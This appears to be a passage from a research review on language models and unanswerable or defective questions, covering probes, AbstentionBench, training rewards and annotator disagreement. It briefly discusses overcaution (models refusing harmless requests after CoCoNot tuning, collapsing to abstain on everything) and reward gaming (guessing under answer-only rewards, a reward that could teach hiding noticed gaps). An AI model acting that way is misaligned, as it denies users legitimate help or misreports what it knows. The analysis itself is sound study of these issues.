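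A signal that works for single questions can also fail in a conversation. Kamiński and colleagues wrote conversations in which the user reveals a task piece by piece. Probes trained on single questions normally work best at the middle and late layers, but on these conversations their AUROC at those layers was 0.20–0.55 in three of the four models tested. New probes trained on the conversations worked much better, and the researchers used them to decide when a model should ask for more information.

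In one example, the user made six trays of muffins and wants to know how much money selling them will raise. The probe twice prompts the model to ask a question, and the model learns that each tray holds 12 muffins and that each muffin costs $2. The model then answers $144. When the user adds that a quarter of the muffins are for donation, the model corrects its answer to $108. The researchers count the $144 as premature, but nothing in the conversation excerpts suggested a donation, so the probe seems to have had little basis for prompting another question.

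With the new probes, 74–88% of questions came when information was missing, compared with 54–58% for questions asked at random times. This better timing didn't reliably improve the final answers. With the probe, Granite's success rate rose from 59.8% to 68.1%, while Qwen3.5's fell from 76.4% to 69.3%. Simply having the models review everything the user had said before giving a final answer raised the rates to 82.5% for Granite and 83.7% for Qwen3.5. Even when the researchers used the correct labels instead of a probe to decide when to ask, Qwen3.5 succeeded only 72.1% of the time. As in the experiment with company accounts, the models had trouble using the information they received.

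A one-line instruction to abstain when necessary also did better than the probe on single questions in all four models. The instruction raised Qwen3.5's rate of correct behaviour from 37.8% to 63.6%, while the probe raised it to 58.9%.

### Whether the model uses the signal

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information about a question, but not that the model uses this information when it responds. The same hidden state might also reveal whether the question began with a capital letter, which is unlikely to affect the answer. Kamiński and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to what a probe can detect.

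*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) shows that a model's responses can fail to reflect information that a probe can detect in its activations. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B distinguished hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's responses identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a 53-point gap, but AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while the 45.1% also depends on how readily the model flags a case as hazardous.

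Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by changing the signal and seeing whether the response changes. Slobodkin and colleagues removed from Flan-UL2's hidden states the information that a linear probe could use to detect unanswerable questions. On SQuAD 2.0, the F1 of the model's abstentions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, which suggests that the model used some of that information. However, its exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the removal affected more than abstention.

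In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, Lavi and colleagues strengthened or weakened the signal that a question is unanswerable. They computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. Adding a large multiple of this direction to the hidden states made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting the same multiple reduced these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%.

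The direction affects abstention, but it may represent a tendency to reply "unanswerable" more than recognition of a defect. Lavi and colleagues calculated candidate directions at several layers and token positions, then chose the one that most increased the probability of that reply. The direction does carry some information about the questions, since it classified them with F1 scores of about 76–96 on the datasets it was derived from. A better test would strengthen the direction only slightly, then check whether the model abstained more on unanswerable questions but not on answerable ones, and whether it could name the missing fact.

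## How training changes the response to defective questions

Models often answer questions that they can recognise as defective. A popular explanation is that each stage of training after pretraining teaches them to. According to this explanation, nearly every example request in instruction tuning comes with an answer; in preference training, people rank a reply that answers above one that doesn't; and in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the automatic check accepts only an answer.

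The premise about automatic checks is true by design unless a developer changes the check. The other two premises depend on what developers put in their data, and the evidence on them is mixed.

### Early reports on instruction tuning

Two studies from 2023 reached opposite conclusions. In one, Zhangyue Yin and colleagues built SelfAware, which combines 1,032 questions without a known answer, gathered from sites such as Quora, with 2,337 answerable ones from older collections. They measured how well 20 models flagged the unanswerable questions. GPT-4 did best, with an F1 of about 75, compared with 85 for people. Instruction tuning seemed to help, since the InstructGPT models did better than the original GPT-3, and Alpaca and Vicuna did better than LLaMA, the model they were based on.

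Part of that gain may be a change in wording. The scoring compared replies with stock phrases such as "The answer is unknown", which a model with only pretraining is unlikely to write. Alpaca and Vicuna were also trained on text from OpenAI's models, which already declined some questions, so their training examples included some replies that declined to answer.

Ankit Pal and colleagues, who created the medical test Med-HALT, concluded by contrast that instruction tuning and preference training made models worse at avoiding invented answers, most clearly in the Llama family and less so in OpenAI's models and Falcon. In one part of the test, models are given invented, nonsensical medical questions. In another, "None of the above" replaces the right option in an exam question, and in a third, models have to judge an answer suggested in the prompt. But only the nonsensical questions are defective.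 An exam question whose right option is "None of the above" has a determinate answer, and endorsing a suggested answer is closer to sycophancy.

Both studies are out of date because they tested models from 2023 or earlier. They also compared finished models, which makes it hard to tell what each stage of training contributed.

### AbstentionBench, stage by stage

Kirichenko and colleagues could separate the stages of training because the research institute Ai2 released versions of its Tülu 3 models from after each one. To build AbstentionBench, they reviewed 82 data sets and ended up with 20. These contain more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, along with answerable ones for comparison. They made three of the sets themselves by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems, so a word problem might become "How many does she have left?"

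The 20 models tested included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. All date from early 2025 or before and are several generations behind current models. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average abstention recall, at 71%, and GPT-4o had 69%. Recall was nearly perfect on a small set of questions that nobody can answer and close to zero on MediQ, whose multiple-choice medical questions omit all information about the patient. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 had a recall of 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Precision was close to 100% on most of the data sets, so needless abstention was rare.

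For Tülu 3, the averages after each stage were:

| Stage | 8B: right answers | 8B: abstention recall | 70B: right answers | 70B: abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only (Llama 3.1) | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Instruction tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| Preference training | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

The first row is a shaky starting point, because the LLM judge may have mistaken some of the untuned models' rambling continuations for abstention.

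Instruction tuning raised recall for most kinds of question but sharply lowered it for those with missing context. Since 12 of the 20 data sets test missing context, this helps explain why the smaller model's average didn't rise. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that Tülu's training examples included few requests with incomplete context. The examples did include CoCoNot's training set, and AbstentionBench uses CoCoNot's test questions, so some of the improvement elsewhere may come from practice on very similar requests.

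Both observations suggest that instruction tuning has no fixed effect on abstention. The tuning examples seem to nearly always give answers when the context is incomplete, where Tülu got worse, but they showed the model how to decline the kinds of request that CoCoNot covers.

### What the rankings reward

Preference training added ten percentage points of recall at both sizes, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that raters prefer answers. One reason may be that Ai2 had GPT-4o score many of the responses for honesty and truthfulness as well as helpfulness, so a reply that pointed out a problem could be preferred.

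In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Omar Shaikh and colleagues found that language models do less than people to establish a shared understanding in conversation, and that training on current preference data reduces this behavior further. AbstentionBench can't show this drawback of training. The researchers took human conversations about teaching, emotional support and persuasion, and had models write one speaker's turns. They then counted how often the models and the people asked what the other person meant, acknowledged what they said or followed up on it.

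The two findings are compatible because AbstentionBench defines abstention broadly. Preference training could make caveats and corrections more common while making clarifying questions rarer. A rater comparing two finished replies can see the value of a correction immediately, but can't see the value of a clarifying question such as "Which year do you mean?" until the user has answered it. Kim and colleagues showed that human raters appreciate corrections, so the premise about raters seems right for clarifying questions but mostly wrong for false presuppositions.

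### The drop in reasoning models

The best-known result from Kirichenko and colleagues is that reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24 percentage points in two reasoning models, compared with the instruction-tuned models they were made from. Abstention recall fell from 66% in Llama 3.3 70B to 46% in DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 71% in Qwen2.5 32B to 43% in s1.1. The reasoning models therefore abstained correctly about a third less often. The drop also appeared on mathematics and science problems, where reasoning models are supposed to be strongest.

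Neither reasoning model was itself trained with verifiable rewards, although people often cite this result as evidence against them. DeepSeek made its distilled Llama by further supervised training on reasoning written by a larger model, R1, and s1.1 was made in much the same way with only 1,000 examples. The 24-point difference is therefore more informative about the effect of imitating reasoning that ends in an answer. AbstentionBench's direct evidence on verifiable rewards is the last row of the Tülu table, where recall fell by one or two points. A drop this small leaves room for doubt, although recall fell at both model sizes.

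When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model got more problems right, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one collection of school mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for o1 were less consistent. On science problems, its abstention recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at the default and 60% at high effort.

The models' reasoning also contained doubts that were missing from their final answers. When the LLM judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, it found more abstention on the defective questions, but also more on sound ones, so precision fell. This was a particular problem for s1.1, whose developers encouraged it to write "Wait" and check its own work. Doubt in the reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model has recognized a defect.

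A long system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) raised recall in ordinary and reasoning models with little loss of precision. It told the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to question the user when a request was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt fixes the underlying problem. The prompt also named several of the defects in the test, which real users won't do. Still, if a paragraph of instructions can change the behaviour, training can't have removed the ability altogether.

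Newer models show a similar pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of six models, including Qwen3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B. Overall, the instruction-tuned versions did better on questions that called for abstention than on answerable ones, while the reasoning versions did worse. Every model's prompt warned of missing information and told the model to stop as soon as it found any. The reasoning models typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. When they failed to abstain, they often estimated the missing number, as in "A common number of students on a campus is X".

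### Why an answer-only check favours guessing

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each problem, and training makes the ones that score above the average more likely. The effect on abstention depends on the scores. Here are three ways to assign them:

| What the model does | Only right answers count | Credit for abstaining on defective problems | Part credit for any abstention |
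|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a sound problem correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers a sound problem wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstains on a sound problem | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Answers a defective problem | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstains on a defective problem | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard but sound problem. It answers correctly twice, answers wrongly ten times and abstains four times. If only right answers earn credit, the average score is 0.125, and training makes the right answers more likely and everything else less likely. Abstaining scores no better than a wrong answer, which creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in tests. If each abstention earns 0.4, the average rises to 0.225. Abstentions now score above average, so training makes them more likely too.

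A typical training set has no defective problems, so the model can't learn that an answer to one would be worthless. It answers them as it learned to answer sound problems.

### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only right answers. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Refusals on unanswerable questions fell in all four models, a loss Shi and colleagues call the hallucination tax. On Sun and colleagues' altered school problems, for example, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct refused 30% of the time before the training and 8% afterwards.

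They also built a set of training problems, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), as a remedy. The model o3-mini rewrote competition problems to make them unanswerable, using the same five kinds of defect as Sun and colleagues' school problems. It could choose the most suitable change or decline to make one. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged about 87% of the rewrites to be unanswerable, although their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52). Training may therefore reward a model for giving up on roughly one in eight of these problems when it could have solved them.

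For unanswerable problems, the SUM reward gives credit only for the exact words "I don't know", even when a more informative reply is possible. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem states that the numbers start at 1, which makes the erased number 7, but the SUM version omits this fact. Given the SUM version, a model with the standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained with SUM replied "I don't know" after reasoning that infinitely many combinations were possible. In fact, the erased number could only be 7, 21, 37 or 40. The most informative reply would list these four numbers or ask where the sequence starts.

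Replacing 10% of the training problems with SUM problems had a large effect on three of the four models. The table gives figures for standard reinforcement learning before each arrow and for the mixture after it.

| Model | Refusals: altered school problems | Refusals: SelfAware | Right answers: school mathematics | Right answers: competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
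| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Training with this reward should make a model lose some right answers. Let *u* be the model's estimate of the probability that a problem is defective, and *q* the probability that the model solves the problem if it is sound. The expected reward is (1 − *u*)*q* for answering and *u* for abstaining. If the model can't tell defective problems from sound ones, *u* is the share of defective problems in the training set. When that share is 10%, answering has the higher expected reward only if *q* is above 0.11, so the model gains by abstaining on the hardest sound problems. At 30% the threshold is 0.43, and at 50% the model would do best to abstain every time.

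Real models can partly distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems, so the effect is milder, but still in the predicted direction. When half the training problems came from SUM, Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%. The losses on competition problems in the table are less certain, because that test has only 40 problems and Qwen2.5-Math lost as much as any other model even though it hardly learned to abstain.

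The SelfAware results don't show that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. Shi and colleagues take them as a sign of this because SelfAware has nothing to do with mathematics, but they used only its unanswerable questions, and all their answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question, answerable or not, would have scored 100% on the SelfAware questions.

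### Unanswerable examples in supervised training

Developers can also add abstentions to the examples in supervised training. NVIDIA's ChatQA, a family of models for answering questions about documents, is an early case, described by Zihan Liu and colleagues in 2024. Annotators marked every part of a document that helped to answer a question. The developers then deleted those parts and set the target reply to a sentence saying that the model could not find the answer in the context. They used about 1,500 such examples, which they considered a good trade-off between answerable and unanswerable cases, and reported that this small number made the models less likely to invent answers. Tülu's training data seems to have lacked examples of this kind.

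CoCoNot covers more defects, with roughly 11,000 training requests paired with suitable refusals or corrections. Brahman and colleagues found that further training all the weights of an already tuned model made it refuse too many harmless requests and weakened its general abilities. They got a better balance by training low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. They also reduced needless refusals with preference training on requests that resemble the problematic ones but deserve an answer.

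In both projects, the training examples determine which defects the model learns to handle. A model trained only on documents with deleted passages won't necessarily learn to correct a false presupposition.

### Rewards for stopping early

Tsvilodub and colleagues, writing in September 2026, tried to make reasoning models act on the gaps they notice. Their reward, SURE, gives credit for a right answer or a correct abstention and deducts points for reasoning that continues after the model has mentioned missing information:

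reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*,

where *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning and *k* is the position of the first one that mentions a gap. If no sentence does, there is no deduction.

Suppose a model notes in its tenth sentence that the dog's weight is missing. Its reward is 0.63 if it abstains after 40 sentences in total, and 0.92 if it abstains after 12. If it guesses after 40 sentences instead, its reward is 0.13, while a model that guesses without ever mentioning the gap gets 0.5. In principle, this difference could train a model not to mention missing information. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but in practice the reasoning got 44% shorter on average.

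About 60% of the training set was unanswerable questions, some of them from AbstentionBench. The table gives averages for three models with about 4 billion parameters on other AbstentionBench questions.

| Training | Recall: subjective or false-premise questions | Recall: other defects | Right answers: comparison questions for the first group | Right answers: other comparison questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
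| None | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
| Reward for right responses only | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |
| The same, with a penalty for length | 73% | 84% | 57% | 64% |
| SURE | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |

The plain reward raised recall more than SURE did, but SURE had the advantage of preserving the models' accuracy on answerable questions. Judging by these figures, the paper's title overstates how much efficient reasoning improves abstention. The results also show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage abstention, since all three rewards included credit for correct abstentions and raised recall.

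### Part credit for giving up

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (October 2026), Arora, Liu and colleagues give partial credit for any abstention. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores *c* and a wrong answer scores 0, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *c*. Apart from a change of units, this is the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. Developers don't have to label any problem as defective, because a model that keeps failing a problem learns that it scores higher by abstaining.

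The difficulty is that ordinary training with this reward can collapse. With *c* at 0.4, Qwen3 1.7B ended up abstaining on every training problem. The reason is that a response has to occur before training can make it more likely, and the average reward gives rare responses very little weight. Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − *c*) log *P*(right) + *c* log(1 − *P*(wrong)).

The logarithm of a probability falls steeply as the probability nears zero, so the pressure to find right answers stays strong even when they are rare. In a simplified model with three outcomes, suppose the system abstains 99% of the time and splits the rest evenly between right and wrong answers. With *c* at 0.4, the objective's slope towards right answers is about 0.003 for the average reward and 0.6 for the new objective, about 200 times as steep.

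Researchers trained Qwen3 4B on sound mathematics problems at five values of *c*, which sets how cautious the model should be. Each value had its own instruction, from "always attempt an answer" to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". On problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have abstained on at least 73% of the problems. Losing those few right answers is worthwhile for someone who would otherwise have to check every answer, but the abstentions reflect the model's limits rather than defects in the problems.

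Arora and colleagues also tested their model on defective questions, using AbstentionBench. Its F1 for abstention rose from 0.47 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.68 at *c* = 0.8, compared with 0.59 for the standard instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B. These scores are limited evidence of transfer from mathematics, because about 45% of the test questions called for abstention, so a program that always abstained would score about 0.6. They also acknowledge that their model abstains on sound questions that are too hard for it, and AbstentionBench counts these abstentions as errors.

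### Which stages help with which defects

Questions that nobody can answer need the least special training. The leading models in AbstentionBench handled only this kind well, perhaps because ordinary text often describes the answers as unknown.

Instruction tuning and preference training both help models handle false presuppositions, as long as the examples include corrections and the raters value them. Results from Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can help too, but their figures combine false premises with matters of opinion and don't show whether the models corrected the premise or merely declined to answer.

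Standard training handles missing context worse than any other defect. Tülu's instruction tuning reduced recall on questions with missing context, and rewarding only correct answers made models refuse fewer incomplete mathematics problems. Missing context is also the easiest defect to fix, because a developer can delete a fact from a passage or problem and, in most cases, know that the question can no longer be answered. Including a modest share of such examples in either instruction tuning or reinforcement learning makes a large difference.

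Ambiguous questions and those that omit a detail about the user are harder to train for. Preference training may make models abstain on them more often and ask fewer clarifying questions, and rewarding "I don't know" leaves the dog's owner without a dose. Training for these questions should reward a useful question or a list of possible interpretations, as do the methods that simulate the rest of the conversation or reward a model for covering every valid answer.

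## Disagreement over whether a question is answerable

Training a model to abstain and testing whether it does so both require people to label which questions have an answer, and these people often disagree. Suppose an app's privacy policy bars children under 13 from using the app, and a user asks, "Who is allowed to use the app?" One reader infers that anyone aged 13 or over may use it. Another, who has read the policy just as accurately, considers the question unanswerable because the policy only identifies one group that can't.

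### Why careful readers disagree

Two people can label the same question differently for at least four reasons:

- Carelessness: one of them misses the answer. A Google user asked who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day*. Annotators found no answer, although the Wikipedia page in front of them named Vivica A. Fox.
- Different evidence: they look in different places. The Wikipedia page on the second season of *This Is Us* didn't give its DVD release date, but a web search turns up 11 September 2018.
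- Different readings of the question: "Who can contact me through the app?" could be about messages from other users or about the company's own use of contact details.
- Different standards for an answer: one person accepts a partial or inferred answer and the other doesn't, as with the rule about children under 13.

Only carelessness is plain error. In the other three cases, both labels can be right, each for its own source, reading or standard.

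Ravichander, Black and colleagues (2019), in *Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, studied disagreement among experts. Crowdworkers who had seen only an app's store page asked 1,750 questions about 35 apps, and seven people with legal training marked the sentences in each privacy policy that answered them. In a sample of 100 questions, the experts agreed on 74. Eleven of the 26 disagreements came from different readings of the question, four from different evidence, three from different readings of the policy and two from partial answers. The remaining six had other causes, such as uncertainty over whether a general promise to follow the policy answers a question about the misuse of DNA data.

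None of the 26 disagreements counts as carelessness, partly because the researchers assumed that every expert's judgement was a valid legal opinion. They also didn't count a disagreement when experts marked overlapping text or when only one expert dissented.

### Rechecking "unanswerable" questions

Asai and Choi rechecked 450 questions from Natural Questions and 350 from TyDi QA, all of which the original annotators had unanimously found unanswerable from the page supplied. The table shows why each question had no answer. The TyDi QA column combines five languages.

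| Reason | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|
| A factual question paired with a page that lacks the answer | 25% | 61% |
| The answer needs a longer explanation than any one paragraph gives | 20% | 7% |
| The answer needs facts from several places | 6% | 15% |
| The question is too vague or badly formed | 38% | 8% |
| The question has a false premise | 3% | 2% |
| The page contained the answer after all | 8% | 7% |

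Only the last row consists of mislabelled questions, and its rate is close to the 7% found in a sample from SQuAD 2.0. So even when annotators all agree that a question has no answer, they may have missed one, which is easy to do on a page with over a hundred paragraphs. Whether the questions in the first three rows are answerable depends on the source and on what form an answer may take. If a question counts as answerable whenever someone could work out the answer from the web, up to 59% of the Natural Questions sample and 90% of the TyDi QA sample are answerable. The true shares are somewhat lower, because the researchers found no answer anywhere for some factual questions.

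Some of the answers the annotators found are open to dispute. They answered a search for the number of pages in *Around the World in 80 Days* with 130, from an Amazon listing for one paperback. Other editions have different page counts, so a stricter annotator could call the question underspecified.

For Natural Questions, the researchers first classified 100 questions and agreed on the reason for about 70% of them. After discussing the common confusions and settling how to handle them, they agreed on more than 90% of new questions. But other rules could also be reasonable. For example, if the answer appeared only in a page's infobox (the summary table at the side), they counted it as missing from the page, because TyDi QA leaves infoboxes out. Someone reading the page on a screen would say it contains the answer.

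Different research groups seem to find a fairly similar mix of unanswerable questions. Ravichander and colleagues independently examined 100 unanswerable items from Natural Questions. They found that 54% were questions that the page didn't answer or that Wikipedia was unlikely to answer, 34% were incomplete, vague or not questions at all, and 2% had false presuppositions. The figures for Asai and Choi's closest categories are 51%, 38% and 3%.

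### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose two annotators agree on 80 of 100 questions, and each labels half of them answerable. They would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. If each had labelled 80% of the questions answerable, they would agree on 68 by chance (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and the same 80 agreements would give a kappa of 0.375.

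In *Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) report a kappa of 0.74 for agreement between experts on whether programming questions are answerable. Each question asks for code and comes with descriptions of three functions from a software library. The experts judged whether those functions were enough to fulfil all of the request, part of it or none of it. One unanswerable question asks for a web page, but its functions come from a library that compresses neural networks.

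Conversation is harder to label. In *Do we need to answer that question?*, Decker, Amblard and Breitholtz (2026) had a language model write questions about a recorded conversation, then asked annotators whether later turns answered each question fully, partly or not at all. Annotators agreed 80% of the time, but kappa was only 0.53. They identified unanswered questions fairly consistently but had more trouble separating partial answers from full ones.

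| Material | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions | about 84% | about 37% | 0.74 |
| TyDi QA | 87% | about 51% | about 0.73 |
| Natural Questions | 79% | about 52% | about 0.56 |
| Questions about conversations | 80% | about 57% | 0.53 |

The figures marked "about" are estimates from the published agreement rates or kappas and the overall mix of labels. The programming and conversation figures differ by only about four points in raw agreement but by much more in kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Most questions about the conversations were labeled "not answered", so annotators would often have agreed on them by chance.

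Expertise isn't the only possible explanation for the programming result. The labelers judged whether correct code could be written from three short descriptions, and they had a separate label for partial answers. The researchers also made the defective items themselves. They replaced the functions a request needed, added a second request on a similar topic that the functions couldn't meet, or substituted a request from another data set, so many of the items are probably clear-cut. One of the three sets of labels they compared also came from a discussion among four experts. Labelers might agree less on questions from working programmers.

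### Turning five labels into one

Most tests need a single label for each question. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, collected one annotation for each of 307,373 training questions and five for each development and test question. Under the official scoring rule, described in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020), a question is unanswerable if fewer than two of the five annotators found an answer, so it can count as answerable even if three of them found none.

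This asymmetry makes sense because annotators can easily overlook an answer on a long page, but two of them are unlikely to imagine one independently. However, the rule also labels many questions "answerable" when annotators disagree because they apply different standards. The rule probably helps explain why about 50% of the training questions count as unanswerable, compared with 41% of the development questions.

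Suppose three of five annotators accept "anyone aged 13 or over" as the answer to "Who is allowed to use the app?" and two find no answer. A model's score then depends on how the test's designers combine the labels.

| Rule | Label | Score for "13 or over" | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two must find an answer | Answerable | 1 | 0 |
| Majority vote | Answerable | 1 | 0 |
| All five must find an answer | Unanswerable | 0 | 1 |
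| Drop contested questions | None | Not scored | Not scored |
| Keep the distribution | 60% answerable | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With a forced binary label, a model that abstains scores zero, the same as one that invents an answer, even though two of the five annotators would have approved of abstaining. The label can also change with the choice of annotators. If 60% of all possible annotators would find an answer, the majority of a random panel of five would still find none 32% of the time.

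Disagreement over whether a question is answerable affects how systems score. A BERT model that Ravichander and colleagues tested wrongly labelled 124 answerable questions about privacy policies as unanswerable. For 19 of them, at least one legal expert had also found no answer in the policy. Asai and Choi noticed that their system sometimes found the correct answer to the mislabelled items in Natural Questions and lost credit for it.

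Disagreement also limits what a high score can show. The system that matched the final answerability label on 82.5% of Natural Questions did so more often than two annotators matched each other (78.9%). Individual annotators matched the majority label 85.6% of the time, but this figure is slightly too high because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority.

### Voting, dropping the question or keeping the split

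Majority voting works best against careless mistakes. If each annotator independently makes a mistake on 10% of questions, a majority of three is wrong on 2.8% and a majority of five on 0.9%. *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025), a collection of questions in languages of West Asia and North Africa, uses three annotators for each test question. In one Turkish example, two gave the same answer and the third found none, so the scoring ignores the third. In an Azerbaijani example, one annotator chose a plausible but wrong answer, and the other two outvoted that annotator. Voting can't resolve differences in how people read a question or what standards they apply. If 40% of people read a question differently from the rest, adding annotators only makes it clearer which reading is more common.

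Dropping contested questions makes a test's labels easier to defend. *QuALITY* (2021), a set of questions about long texts, keeps a question only if most annotators agree on its answer and most consider it answerable and unambiguous. This filter kept 6,737 of 7,620 questions (88.4%), and new annotators later considered 98.5% of a sample answerable and unambiguous. Filtering suits a test of reading, where ambiguity is a nuisance, better than a test of abstention, because it removes the questions where deciding whether to answer is hardest. A model's score on the remaining questions will probably overstate how well it handles real users' questions.

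Researchers can also exclude a whole dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues left Natural Questions out of AbstentionBench because many of the questions labelled unanswerable from the accompanying text could be answered without it. Slobodkin and colleagues had used the same version of the dataset to train and test their probes.

Keeping the distribution preserves information that the other two methods discard. Decker and colleagues averaged their two annotators' labels for whether a question was answered, but kept both annotators' ratings of how relevant it was. They also separately analyzed the questions on which the two relevance ratings agreed. The full set of ratings differed significantly between types of conversation, such as casual chats and radio discussions, but the agreed subset did not. Decker and colleagues suggest that the disagreements reflect real features of the conversations.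 However, differences are also harder to detect in a smaller subset.

Scoring against a distribution leaves the highest-scoring response the same. In the example above, answering still scores higher than abstaining, but by 0.2 instead of 1. The main drawback is the expense of collecting enough annotations, since five annotators give only a rough estimate of the split. If three of five find an answer, the true share could be from about 15% to 95%. With 15 of 25, the range is about 39% to 79%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues collected 25 annotations for only 302 questions.

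The best method therefore depends on why people disagree. A vote is enough when some people simply missed the answer, but the disagreement is worth keeping when they read the question differently or apply different standards. A model can also give a reply that satisfies both sides. For example, the reply "The policy only rules out children under 13" gives the user everything the policy contains without claiming that everyone else may use the app.

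### Judging the response is a second measurement

Even if every question is labelled correctly, someone still has to decide whether a model abstained. The reply about the policy, for example, could count as an answer, an abstention or a partial answer. AbstentionBench counts caveats and partial answers as abstention. Its human annotators first sorted responses into full abstention, partial abstention and no abstention, then discussed any response they disagreed on.

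The LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with the final human labels on 88% of about 150 test responses (95% confidence interval about 82% to 92%). The responses came from only two models, and none were to questions from the mathematics and science sets.

The effect of the judge's errors on abstention recall depends on three quantities:

- *R* is the true recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model really abstains.
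- *s* is the share of real abstentions that the judge recognises.
- *f* is the share of real answers that the judge mistakes for abstentions.

The judge counts an abstention when it recognises a real one or mistakes an answer for one, so

measured recall = *sR* + *f*(1 − *R*).

If the judge is wrong 12% of the time in both directions, *s* is 0.88 and *f* is 0.12. A true recall of 90% is then measured as 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.804, or about 80%. Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

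*R* = (measured recall − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Equal errors pull every score towards 50%. A true recall of 10% would be measured as about 20%, and even a perfect model would get only 88%.

The errors are not equal. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three judges with nearly the same accuracy and reported how many real abstentions each recognised. The values of *f* below follow from their other figures.

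| Judge | Accuracy | *s* | *f* | A true recall of 90% is measured as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, equal errors | 88% | 88% | 12% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (the one used) | 88% | 83% | about 9% | about 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 75% | about 3% | about 68% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 77% | about 2% | about 70% |

All three judges miss abstentions more often than they report false ones, which mainly lowers the scores of models that abstain well. A judge with the opposite bias would mainly raise the scores of models that seldom abstain. A judge's accuracy alone doesn't show whether its errors raise or lower scores.

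No single pair of error rates for the judge can apply to all of AbstentionBench. With the values for Llama 3.1 8B, measured recall could never go above 83% or below about 9%, yet some published results are nearly perfect and others are close to zero. The judge is probably more accurate on simple replies, such as "I don't know" or a chosen option in a multiple-choice test. Its prompt also includes the label for whether the question calls for abstention, with a warning that the label may be wrong. If the judge relies on that label in doubtful cases, it will count too many replies to defective questions as abstentions and too few replies to sound ones, which would raise both measured recall and precision.

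### Which comparisons survive

If the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model, the measured gaps between models shrink but their ranking stays the same. Qwen2.5 32B had a measured recall of 71%, and s1.1, the reasoning model made from it, had 43%. If the judge had a 12% error rate in both directions, the corrected figures would be 78% and 41%, and the true gap would be 37 points instead of 28.

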